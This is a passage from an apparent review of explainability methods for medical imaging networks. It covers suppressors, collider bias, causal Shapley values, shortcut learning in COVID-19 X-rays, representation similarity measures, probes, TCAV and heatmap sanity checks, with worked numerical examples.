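Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" age at all. Its output equals y, which is independent of age across patients. When a patient grows older, blood pressure rises by the same amount and the prediction doesn't change. But if a clerk types the wrong age, the age entry x₂ changes while the blood pressure x₁ does not, and the prediction is wrong by the full size of the error. It seems fair to say that the model uses the age entry to make its prediction independent of age.

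A clinician may want either answer. A doctor who suspects a typing error, or whose patient has no recorded age, needs an explanation that is true to the model, because it shows how strongly the model depends on that entry. A doctor who wants to tell the patient what the risk factors are, or to choose which one to treat, needs an explanation that is true to the data, although choosing what to treat requires more than that.

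A clinician who confuses the two might tell patients that age protects them, or might reject an excellent model because it relies on something medically irrelevant. In the worked example, removing age would cut the share of variation the model explains from 100% to 50%. The mistake is especially easy to make with sensitive characteristics. Wilming and colleagues describe a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease that is equally common in both. A model that subtracts this difference gives sex a weight and diagnoses both groups better, but a clinician who saw only the attribution might think that sex affects the risk, or that the model is biased.

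### Collider bias

Suppression is part of a more general problem in causal reasoning. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, such as a blood pressure reading that depends on both disease and age. The causes may be unrelated in the population, but they become related once we know the collider's value, because the more of that value one cause explains, the less is left for the other to explain. This false association is called collider bias.

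Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their invented model, blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this population 15% of people have diabetes, whatever they eat for breakfast. Suppose the reading is 125. If breakfast contained 30 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 81%. If it contained 60 grams, the probability is about 3%, because the food accounts for most of the rise. Carbohydrate therefore gets negative Shapley values when it is high, as though a large breakfast prevented diabetes.

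Their remedy changes what the calculation does with the other inputs. Ordinary Shapley values ask how much the expected outcome changes when C becomes known to someone who has observed G. Martin and Haufe instead ask how much it changes when someone has set G from outside, which causal researchers write as do(G):

importance of C given G = E[Y | C, do(G)] − E[Y | do(G)]

If a doctor fixed a patient's glucose with an infusion, the reading would give no evidence about diabetes for the size of the breakfast to explain away. Both terms are therefore 0.15, and their difference is 0. The method then averages such differences over all sets of other inputs, using the usual Shapley weights. Knowing the size of the breakfast still helps the doctor interpret the glucose reading, but the method counts this towards the importance of glucose.

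In a second invented example, closer to real practice, a model predicts type 2 diabetes from blood glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). BMI alone has a positive association with diabetes, as it should. Ordinary Shapley values make this association negative, because BMI and diabetes both raise the two sugar measures. Causal Shapley values make it positive again.

Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight inputs each and compared the weight of one input before and after adding a second. Where the second input was mainly a collider, the ordinary weight usually changed a lot, while the causal weight stayed the same. An algorithm inferred the causal structure from the data, but the systems were of a kind that such algorithms can solve. On real measurements of eight proteins, the ordinary values gave one protein a mixed or negative role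 in predicting another, while the causal values kept the slightly positive role it had alone.

In a hospital, the hard part would be drawing the causal diagram, because someone has to know which variables cause which. The method assumes that no hidden cause affects several of them. It also needs two fitted models for every combination of an input and a set of other inputs, which is infeasible for a network with as many inputs as the pneumonia network, which has 63. It doesn't work on images, because a given pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and lung tissue in the next.

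### Can preprocessing remove the problem?

Suppression depends on correlated inputs, so removing the correlations before training might prevent it. Whitening removes them by replacing the inputs with mixtures of themselves that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four whitening methods and a related method, partial regression, in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*.

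The researchers used artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels, each containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Because they had placed the shapes themselves, they knew which pixels a correct explanation should mark. The background pixels were independent in some images and smoothed together in others. Smoothing made the background a suppressor, because a network could use nearby background pixels to remove noise from the shape's pixels. The researchers trained three types of model on four versions of the task, required at least 80% accuracy, and applied 16 attribution methods.

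Smoothing the background made the explanations less accurate. Three of the whitening methods brought average accuracy almost back to the level for independent backgrounds, while the fourth and partial regression helped less. The benefit varied a lot between attribution methods, so any particular one may improve less than the average.

Clark and colleagues found that, for the two-input problem, only partial regression brings the suppressor's weight to zero. This method replaces each input with the part of it that the other inputs cannot predict. In the blood pressure example, the new x₁ is exactly y, so a model needs no other input. But the new x₂ is (n − y)/2, which includes the disease variable and is no longer age in any ordinary sense. With more than two inputs, partial regression is no longer guaranteed to bring the suppressor's weight to zero.

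### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Unlike a suppressor, a shortcut is associated with the outcome, and it predicts the label in the training data without having any medical bearing on it. In the best-known medical example, from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this kind from similar data. The 408 COVID-19 images came from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, matched the diagnosis perfectly.

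The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones also produced a large drop, although the Spanish data came from one region and one research team. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image.

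The researchers first made heatmaps to find out what the networks relied on. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted laterality markers (letters showing the patient's left or right side), arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The researchers then trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders.

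The strongest evidence came from editing the images. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

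Testing at another hospital showed that these networks relied on shortcuts, but such a test can miss a shortcut that works in both places. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well in both datasets, so they could use either to predict COVID-19 if it correlated with the disease at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

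A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, searched the data for shortcuts before anyone relied on a diagnostic model. It trained networks to detect one image property at a time and checked whether that property could separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast each separated the cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can only find shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

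### Do attributions show what the network learned?

The COVID-19 study used heatmaps to identify features the network might rely on, then edited the images to test whether it did. The editing was essential, because a heatmap may mark a feature simply because it stands out, as a laterality marker does: it is a bright, sharp-edged letter on a dark background.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third version had no watermarks.

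The networks trained on confounded photographs learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test photographs with the same pattern but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced photographs scored about 0.89 on every test set. If attributions reveal what a network has learned, they should have assigned much more importance to the watermark in the first group of networks than in the second.

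How the networks had been trained hardly affected how much importance the explanations gave to the watermark. Across five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, the watermark area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced photographs explained 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, gave similar pictures.

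Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark more importance than any other networks did. When Clark and colleagues include these networks, the training data explain between 8% and 31% of the variation, so training does have some effect. These networks' attributions may also be partly faithful, because the unfamiliar watermarks slightly lowered their AUC, from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 on balanced ones.

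In a further test, the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that 0 stood for white instead of black, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and accuracy was about the same. Yet three of the five methods now tended to assign less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. A likely reason is that some methods multiply the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's value, so any pixel stored as 0 receives no importance.

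A second experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 on similar test pictures and 0.64 on balanced ones, a larger failure than with the watermarks. Regardless of training, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones. Only deconvolution behaved roughly as one would hope.

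These results come from one type of network, with default settings and everyday photographs, so the size of the effect in chest X-rays is unknown. Haufe is also an author of the salience, whitening and causal Shapley studies and of the theoretical work on suppressors. Anyone can check the algebra, but the experiments should be repeated by groups that don't include him. Even so, a heatmap that marks a hospital's lettering is weak evidence that a network relies on it. Swapping the lettering and checking whether the network's output changes is a much better test.

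### Why a correlation cannot identify a shortcut

Even a perfect attribution method, one that credited only inputs that the model uses and that correlate with the label, could not separate a shortcut from a sign of disease. For example, in a dataset with equal numbers of X-rays from sick and healthy patients, cloudy lungs might appear in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and so might a certain style of lettering. Both would have a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and a network could learn from either equally well. These correlations can't be used to tell that the virus causes the cloudiness while a hospital's equipment causes the lettering.

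An input can correlate with a disease because it causes the disease (as a genetic mutation might), because the disease causes it, or because something else causes both. The third happened in the COVID-19 data, where the source of the image determined both the lettering and the label. Clark and colleagues point out that neither models nor attribution methods distinguish between these three cases.

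A radiologist can tell the cases apart, but only by knowing something that isn't in the table: a virus doesn't affect the lettering on an X-ray. Where nobody has such knowledge, an intervention can help if it tests the right thing. Editing the lettering shows whether the model relies on it, but not whether it is a sign of disease. Editing out cloudy areas in the lungs, which are a real sign, would also change the prediction, so this test can't distinguish the two. Researchers could instead X-ray patients with and without the disease using the same equipment and lettering rules. A real sign would still differ between the groups, but the lettering would not.

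Some non-causal associations are still safe to use. For example, a gene might cause both a disease and a harmless change visible on a scan, and the scan would then predict the disease in any hospital where the gene works the same way. Whether an association will hold elsewhere depends on what produces it, which an attribution doesn't show.

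## What can correlations inside the network reveal?

The methods so far mostly relate a network's inputs to its output. Researchers can also study the activations in between. This is especially appealing for images, because a given pixel shows different things in different X-rays, while a hidden unit can respond to the same pattern wherever it appears, so its activations may match something a doctor would recognise.

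To look for correlations inside a network, a researcher runs it on many images and records one layer's activations in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. This table is the layer's representation of the images. The researcher can compare it with the table from another layer or network, or with labels that doctors have supplied, such as whether a chest drain is visible.

### Comparing layers and networks

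Comparing two tables column by column doesn't work, because training doesn't fix which unit does what. Suppose one network has two units, one that measures fluid around the lungs (F) and one that measures heart size (H), while a second network has the units F + H and F − H. If F and H are independent and vary equally, no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other, yet both networks hold the same information.

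Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for weighted sums instead. It chooses one set of weights for each table so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = max over a and b of aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a × bᵀΣ_YY b)

Here a and b are the weights, Σ_XY holds the covariances between the units of the two layers, and Σ_XX and Σ_YY hold the covariances within each layer. The fraction is the ordinary correlation between the two sums. CCA then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until one layer has no directions left. In the example, adding the second network's units gives 2F and subtracting them gives 2H, so both canonical correlations are 1.

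Rescaling, rotating or mixing the units of either layer doesn't change the result, as long as the change is an invertible linear transformation (one that can be undone). This property suits questions about what information a layer holds, because the next layer could undo the change with its own weights and leave the output the same.

But the same property makes CCA useless for wide layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that once a layer has at least as many independent units as there are images, any measure with this property gives the same score whatever the layer has learned. With 1,000 units and 500 scans, a weighted sum of the units can match any list of 500 numbers, so every correlation CCA finds is perfect. Medical datasets are often small enough for this to matter.

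One response is to discard the minor directions first. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) keep only enough directions in each layer to explain 99% of its variation, arguing that the rest are mostly noise. They then run CCA on the remaining directions and average the correlations. Using this score to compare layers during training, they found that the layers closest to the input generally settled into their final form first.

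Kornblith and colleagues took a different approach, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares images instead of units. For each network, it records how similar every pair of images is, and then measures how well the two sets of similarities match. If X and Y are the two tables of activations, with each column's average subtracted, the simplest version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if someone rotates the units or rescales them all equally, but it does change if some units are stretched more than others. The networks with units F, H and F + H, F − H still score 1. If the second network's units were 3F and H, CCA would still give 1 but CKA would give 0.78, because fluid now dominates the similarity between patients. Kornblith and colleagues think a measure should register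 this difference, since networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on which directions are large.

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls CKA one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks. CKA requires activations for the whole dataset, which is impractical for large models, so *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) averages estimates over small batches of scans.

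### What the comparisons show in medical networks

*A Progressive and Cross-Domain Deep Transfer Learning Framework for Wrist Fracture Detection* (Karam, El Zini and colleagues, 2022) uses CCA to explain why one way of training a network worked better than another. Both networks started with weights learned from everyday photographs and finished by learning to detect wrist fractures. In between, one also learned to recognise which body part an X-ray showed. That network reached an accuracy of 87% and an AUC of 0.94, compared with 83% and 0.92 for the other.

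Karam and colleagues compared the two networks at 16 layers. The better network's early layers correlated moderately with the other's middle layers, and its last layers correlated with none of the other's layers. They conclude that the extra step let the network extract X-ray features sooner and then learn features that the other network lacked.

This is plausible, but the correlations don't show what any of the features are or whether they caused the higher accuracy. Two networks can also differ by chance. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained networks on the same chest X-rays with the same labels, changing only the random seed. For each X-ray, they found the 10 most similar images according to each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. Two small networks trained this way shared only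 6% of these neighbours, although such networks detected 14 findings with an average AUC of 0.797. Karam and colleagues used a different measure, so this doesn't refute their conclusion, but they would have needed to compare two runs of the same training route to know how much difference to expect by chance.

High similarity is also hard to interpret. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 public networks on chest X-rays and found that agreement depended more on the images' source dataset and view direction than on the medical findings. The choice of similarity measure matters too. When they ranked pairs of networks by shared neighbours and by four other statistics, including two versions of CKA, the correlation between the rankings ranged from about 0 to 0.87.

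Such comparisons are better at showing where a network has changed. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) used CKA to compare four networks before and after further training on a diagnosis. The networks kept more of their original representation when trained to tell healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment than when trained to detect Alzheimer's disease. A developer could use such a comparison to decide which layers to examine, but would need another method to find out what those layers contain.

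### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations reveal a particular finding. Alain and Bengio described the method in 2016. The researcher leaves the network's weights alone, takes the activations h for a set of labelled images, and fits a simple classifier:

p(finding) = s(w · h + b)

Here s is the S-shaped curve from the pneumonia network, and only w and b are learned. To test for chest drains, the researcher would label X-rays by whether a drain is visible, fit the probe on some patients and measure its AUC on others. A high AUC means a weighted sum of the units is enough to recognise drains.

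The probe is kept simple because a sufficiently powerful classifier could find the drain in the original pixels. If the probe were that powerful, its success would reveal little about the network.

Researchers can also use probes to evaluate a network. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), a paper on superposition (the storage of more features than a network has units), uses a linear probe's accuracy to measure the quality of its network's representation. It uses separate images to fit the probe, choose the best version and report the result.

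Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted classifiers to the outputs of frozen networks, essentially probing them for a practical purpose. A classifier for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, had an AUC of 0.886 on the outputs of RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays. They then used X-rays without diagnostic labels to fit a linear mapping from the outputs of another network, the image-reading part of MedGemma, to those of RAD-DINO. The original classifier had an AUC of 0.894 on the mapped outputs, about the same as a new classifier fitted directly to MedGemma's outputs with up to 25,000 labelled X-rays (0.891).

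Two networks that share few nearest neighbours can therefore still hold much of the same diagnostic information, which a linear mapping can convert from one network's form to the other's. CCA ignores differences that such a mapping removes, while a measure based on distances between images counts them. To interpret a low similarity score, the reader needs to know which kind of difference the measure counts.

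### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

A probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Been Kim and colleagues used this direction in 2018 to test whether moving activations towards a concept would raise a network's output. For a network that diagnoses pneumothorax, a researcher would collect X-rays with and without chest drains, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by one layer's activations. The direction v from "no drain" towards "drain" is the concept activation vector (CAV).

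The next step is to take X-rays of patients with pneumothorax and calculate, for each one, how the diagnosis score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S = gradient of the score with respect to h, multiplied by v

The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of these X-rays for which S is positive. Suppose the layer has two units and the drain vector is v = (0.8, 0.6). For an X-ray with the gradient (0.5, 0.2), S is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Five invented X-rays might give these results:

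| X-ray | Gradient for unit 1 | Gradient for unit 2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.30 |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Five images are far too few in practice, and even a meaningless direction will sometimes score this high. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different comparison images and check whether the scores differ reliably from those of random "concepts". The score also does not measure the size of the effect, so it would still be 0.8 if every gradient were a thousand times smaller.

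Kim and colleagues tried the method on a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the most severe, the concepts that doctors use to diagnose it scored high. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm scored fairly high even though it indicates a more severe grade. This was consistent with a known error, in which the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result said she would want the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

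CAVs also have the suppressor problem, because a CAV consists of the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose unit 1 responds to the drain plus some noise, and unit 2 responds to the noise alone. The best drain classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so v points along (1, −1). Now suppose the diagnosis score is −1 times unit 2. Its gradient is (0, −1), so S is positive for every X-ray and the TCAV score is the maximum of 1. But adding a drain to an X-ray changes only unit 1, so it would not affect the diagnosis. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, as Haufe and colleagues did for inputs, changes the direction to (1, 0) and S to 0.

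### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

The main objection to probes, and to any comparison of activations, is that a network's activations may contain information that doesn't affect its output. If a network's score is 3h₁ + 0 × h₂, a probe might detect the drain perfectly from h₂, although h₂ has no effect on the diagnosis. This is probably common. For example, men's and women's chests differ in shape, so a probe on a pneumothorax network could well identify a patient's sex even if the diagnosis didn't depend on it.

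Some of what a probe finds may not come from training. In the study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, a network with random weights shared 3.6% of its nearest neighbours with trained networks on chest X-rays, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Random weights evidently preserve some of an image's structure. A probe study should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network and report the difference.

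Control tasks address the related problem that a probe may learn the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed them in 2019 for language models. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which a probe could learn only by memorising, and subtracted the accuracy on this task from the accuracy on the real one. A version for X-rays could give each patient an arbitrary label and test the probe on other images of the same patients. A probe that did well would be recognising individual patients, which would make its success on real findings less impressive.

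A control task can show that the information comes from the network, but not that the network uses it. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. In their comparison of methods for studying brains and artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list decoding as a way to study how a system represents information, and list causal manipulation separately as a way to study which physical parts produce its behaviour.

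### Changing the activations

The direct test is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. If v has length 1, a researcher can remove the drain direction from an image's activations with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

and run the rest of the network on h′. Suppose X-ray A from the example has the activations (2, 1) and the diagnosis score is 0.5h₁ + 0.2h₂ = 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77. The activations contain 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 units of the drain direction. Removing them leaves (0.24, −0.32), and the probability falls to 0.51. The researcher can also add the direction to an X-ray without a drain, using h′ = h + αv, where α sets the amount, and check whether the probability rises.

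TCAV also measures sensitivity, but only to a tiny step, and it uses only the sign of the result. An intervention measures how much a realistic change affects the output, in units a clinician can understand.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model's internal representations and found that how easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's performance fell without it. Raghu and colleagues had earlier run a related test with small everyday photographs. They restricted a layer of 512 units to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest and, without retraining, got nearly the same accuracy. When they kept individual units instead, chosen at random or for their high activations, they needed far more than 25 to match that accuracy. The network hardly needed the discarded directions for its task, even though a probe might have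 decoded a lot of information from them.

Interventions need controls too. Removing a random direction shows how much damage any removal does. Fitting a new probe after removing the drain direction shows whether information about the drain remains, since a network can store it in several directions. The altered activations may also be unlike any the network produces for a real X-ray, which makes its response hard to interpret. Someone also has to name the concept before testing it, although methods such as sparse autoencoders search for directions without labels.

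For chest drains, the most serious difficulty is that the direction v may represent more than the drain. If nearly all the X-rays with drains also show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), v will partly represent the collapse, and removing v will lower the predicted probability even in a network that ignores drains. Fitting v only on patients who have a pneumothorax, some with drains and some without, reduces this problem. Researchers can also digitally erase the drain from the X-ray, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers. If the predicted probability falls both when they erase the drain and when they remove v from the activations, they have strong evidence that the network relies on drains.

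## What does a heatmap of an image show?

Directions in a network's activations mean little to a radiologist reading an X-ray. A heatmap presents its result in a more familiar form, as a coloured patch on the image. Many methods can compute a heatmap from a trained network, and the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM cover the main ideas.

### The plain gradient

Training relies on the gradient of the error with respect to each weight. A gradient map leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel:

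importance of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here S is the network's score for one diagnosis, such as pneumothorax, before the final step that turns it into a probability. A pixel is bright on the map if a slight change in its value would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network gives the brightness of every pixel on the map. The maps tend to look grainy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.

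The gradient describes only the effect of slight changes, so it can miss the evidence behind a confident score. Suppose a network uses only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its score is x₁ + x₂ up to a maximum of 1. If both pixels are white, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Darkening either pixel slightly leaves the score at 1, so both have a gradient of zero, even though the score depends entirely on them.

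### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Integrated gradients start from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The network receives the black image at α = 0, the X-ray at α = 1, and fainter copies of the X-ray in between. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a limited number of steps. In the two-pixel example, both pixels have the value α, so the score is 2α until α reaches 0.5 and stays at 1 from then on. Each pixel's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each pixel gets the average, 0.5.

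The two attributions add up to 1, which is exactly how much the score rose from the black image. This property, called completeness, holds for any smooth network:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

At each point on the path, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient, summed over all pixels, is the rate at which the score changes. Adding up this rate along the path gives the total change in score, so the attributions sum to that change. If the baseline's score is close to zero, they divide nearly the whole score among the pixels.

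Several different sets of axioms single out the straight-line path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each set fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The axioms also don't determine the baseline, and that choice matters in medicine. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no importance, however the network uses it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the method can assign little importance to the leaked air of a pneumothorax, which is the area a radiologist would examine.

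### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the image's pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Maps in the last convolutional layer respond to larger structures than maps in early layers do, but still show roughly where those structures are.

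The method first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, the average over all positions of how much the score would change with the activation there. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

αₖ = average over positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

For example, suppose a layer has two maps of 2 × 2 cells. Map 1 has a weight of 0.5 and a 4 in its top-left cell. Map 2 has a weight of −1 and a 2 in its bottom-right cell. All other cells are 0.

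| Cell | Map 1 × 0.5 | Map 2 × −1 | Sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The heatmap keeps the 2 at top left and drops the negative corner. If map 1 responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and map 2 to normal lung markings that reach the chest wall, the doctor sees the evidence for a pneumothorax but not the equally strong evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these often belong to other objects in the picture, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. They also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients, which in this example would show only the 2 at bottom right.

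The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which fills the new cells with weighted averages of the old ones. Enlarging the example to 4 × 4 gives:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine cells now have some colour, although the calculation produced only one non-zero number. On a full-size X-ray, the result would be a smooth patch with an apparent centre and a gradual edge, much like the outline of a real lesion. The networks in the original paper have final maps of 14 × 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm across, wider than many lung nodules, and any finer detail would come from the interpolation. The location is even less certain than the cell size suggests,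 because a cell's activation also depends on pixels outside its own square.

Averaging the gradients can also make the heatmap mark cells where a small change wouldn't affect the score. Map 1's weight of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 0.5 in all four cells, or from a gradient of 2 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The heatmap is the same in both cases and marks the top left, but in the second case, changing the top-left activation slightly has no effect on the score. This can't happen in networks that average each map before a final weighted sum, because the gradient is the same in every cell of a map. It can happen in networks with more complicated final layers, including the ones Selvaraju and colleagues tested.

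### What a bright region means

A bright region in a heatmap means, at best, that the output is sensitive to that part of the image in the way the method measures. With the plain gradient, slight changes to those pixels would change the score. With Grad-CAM, filters that are active there tend to raise the score. Neither result shows that the network detected a tumour, since a rib, a drain or lettering could produce the same patch, or that it reasoned as a radiologist would, for instance by comparing the two lungs.

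A heatmap can mark the right region for a diagnosis even when the network gives that diagnosis almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes too small to see to a photograph of a dog and a cat, until the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of the correct dog and cat breeds fell below one in a quadrillion, but Grad-CAM heatmaps for those breeds still marked the right animals. They present this as robustness, and for locating objects it is. But it also means that a heatmap for pneumonia could outline an infected lung while the network gave a probability close to 1 that the patient was healthy.

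### Testing heatmaps against the network

One direct way to check a heatmap is to cover patches of the image and see whether the network's score falls most where the heatmap is brightest. On 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and the effect of covering each patch, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for the earlier methods they tested. Grad-CAM was more faithful by this measure, but the correlation was still weak.

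Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers they randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation to get a sharper image. We can therefore learn very little about the network from the attractive fine detail in those maps.

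With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately as the researchers randomised the network's layers, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But when the researchers ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so features of the photograph itself appear in the map. A radiologist who saw only the strength of the colours could easily mistake the map of a randomised network for that of a working one.

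In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Yet for a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit, and integrated gradients also showed the digit's shape. The medical equivalent would be heatmaps that still highlighted the organs after a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

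Failing these tests is much more informative than passing them. A method passes if its maps depend on the weights at all, even in the wrong way. Grad-CAM passes, for example, although it can mark a cell that has no effect on the score. Some similarity after randomisation is natural, though, because random filters still respond to edges.

### Testing heatmaps against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven heatmap methods with experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset, and their outlines served as the correct answers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to set a realistic standard for the heatmaps. The researchers combined 30 networks for each of three network designs and turned every heatmap into an outline by keeping only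 values above a threshold. They included only X-rays on which the networks had detected the finding, so that wrong diagnoses would not count against the heatmaps.

They used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's brightest pixel falls inside the correct outline. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, one heatmap for pleural effusion had an overlap of only 0.08 but still counted as a hit.

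Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it did worse than the radiologists. In the 2022 revision of the preprint, its average overlap was 26.6% lower than theirs (24.0% in the published version) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation (areas of filled lung) and atelectasis (areas of collapsed lung). It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

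The coarse grid probably explains part of this. A round nodule 1 cm across has an area of about 0.8 cm², while a cell 2.5 cm wide covers 6.25 cm². A heatmap that marked only the right cell would have an overlap of 0.13.

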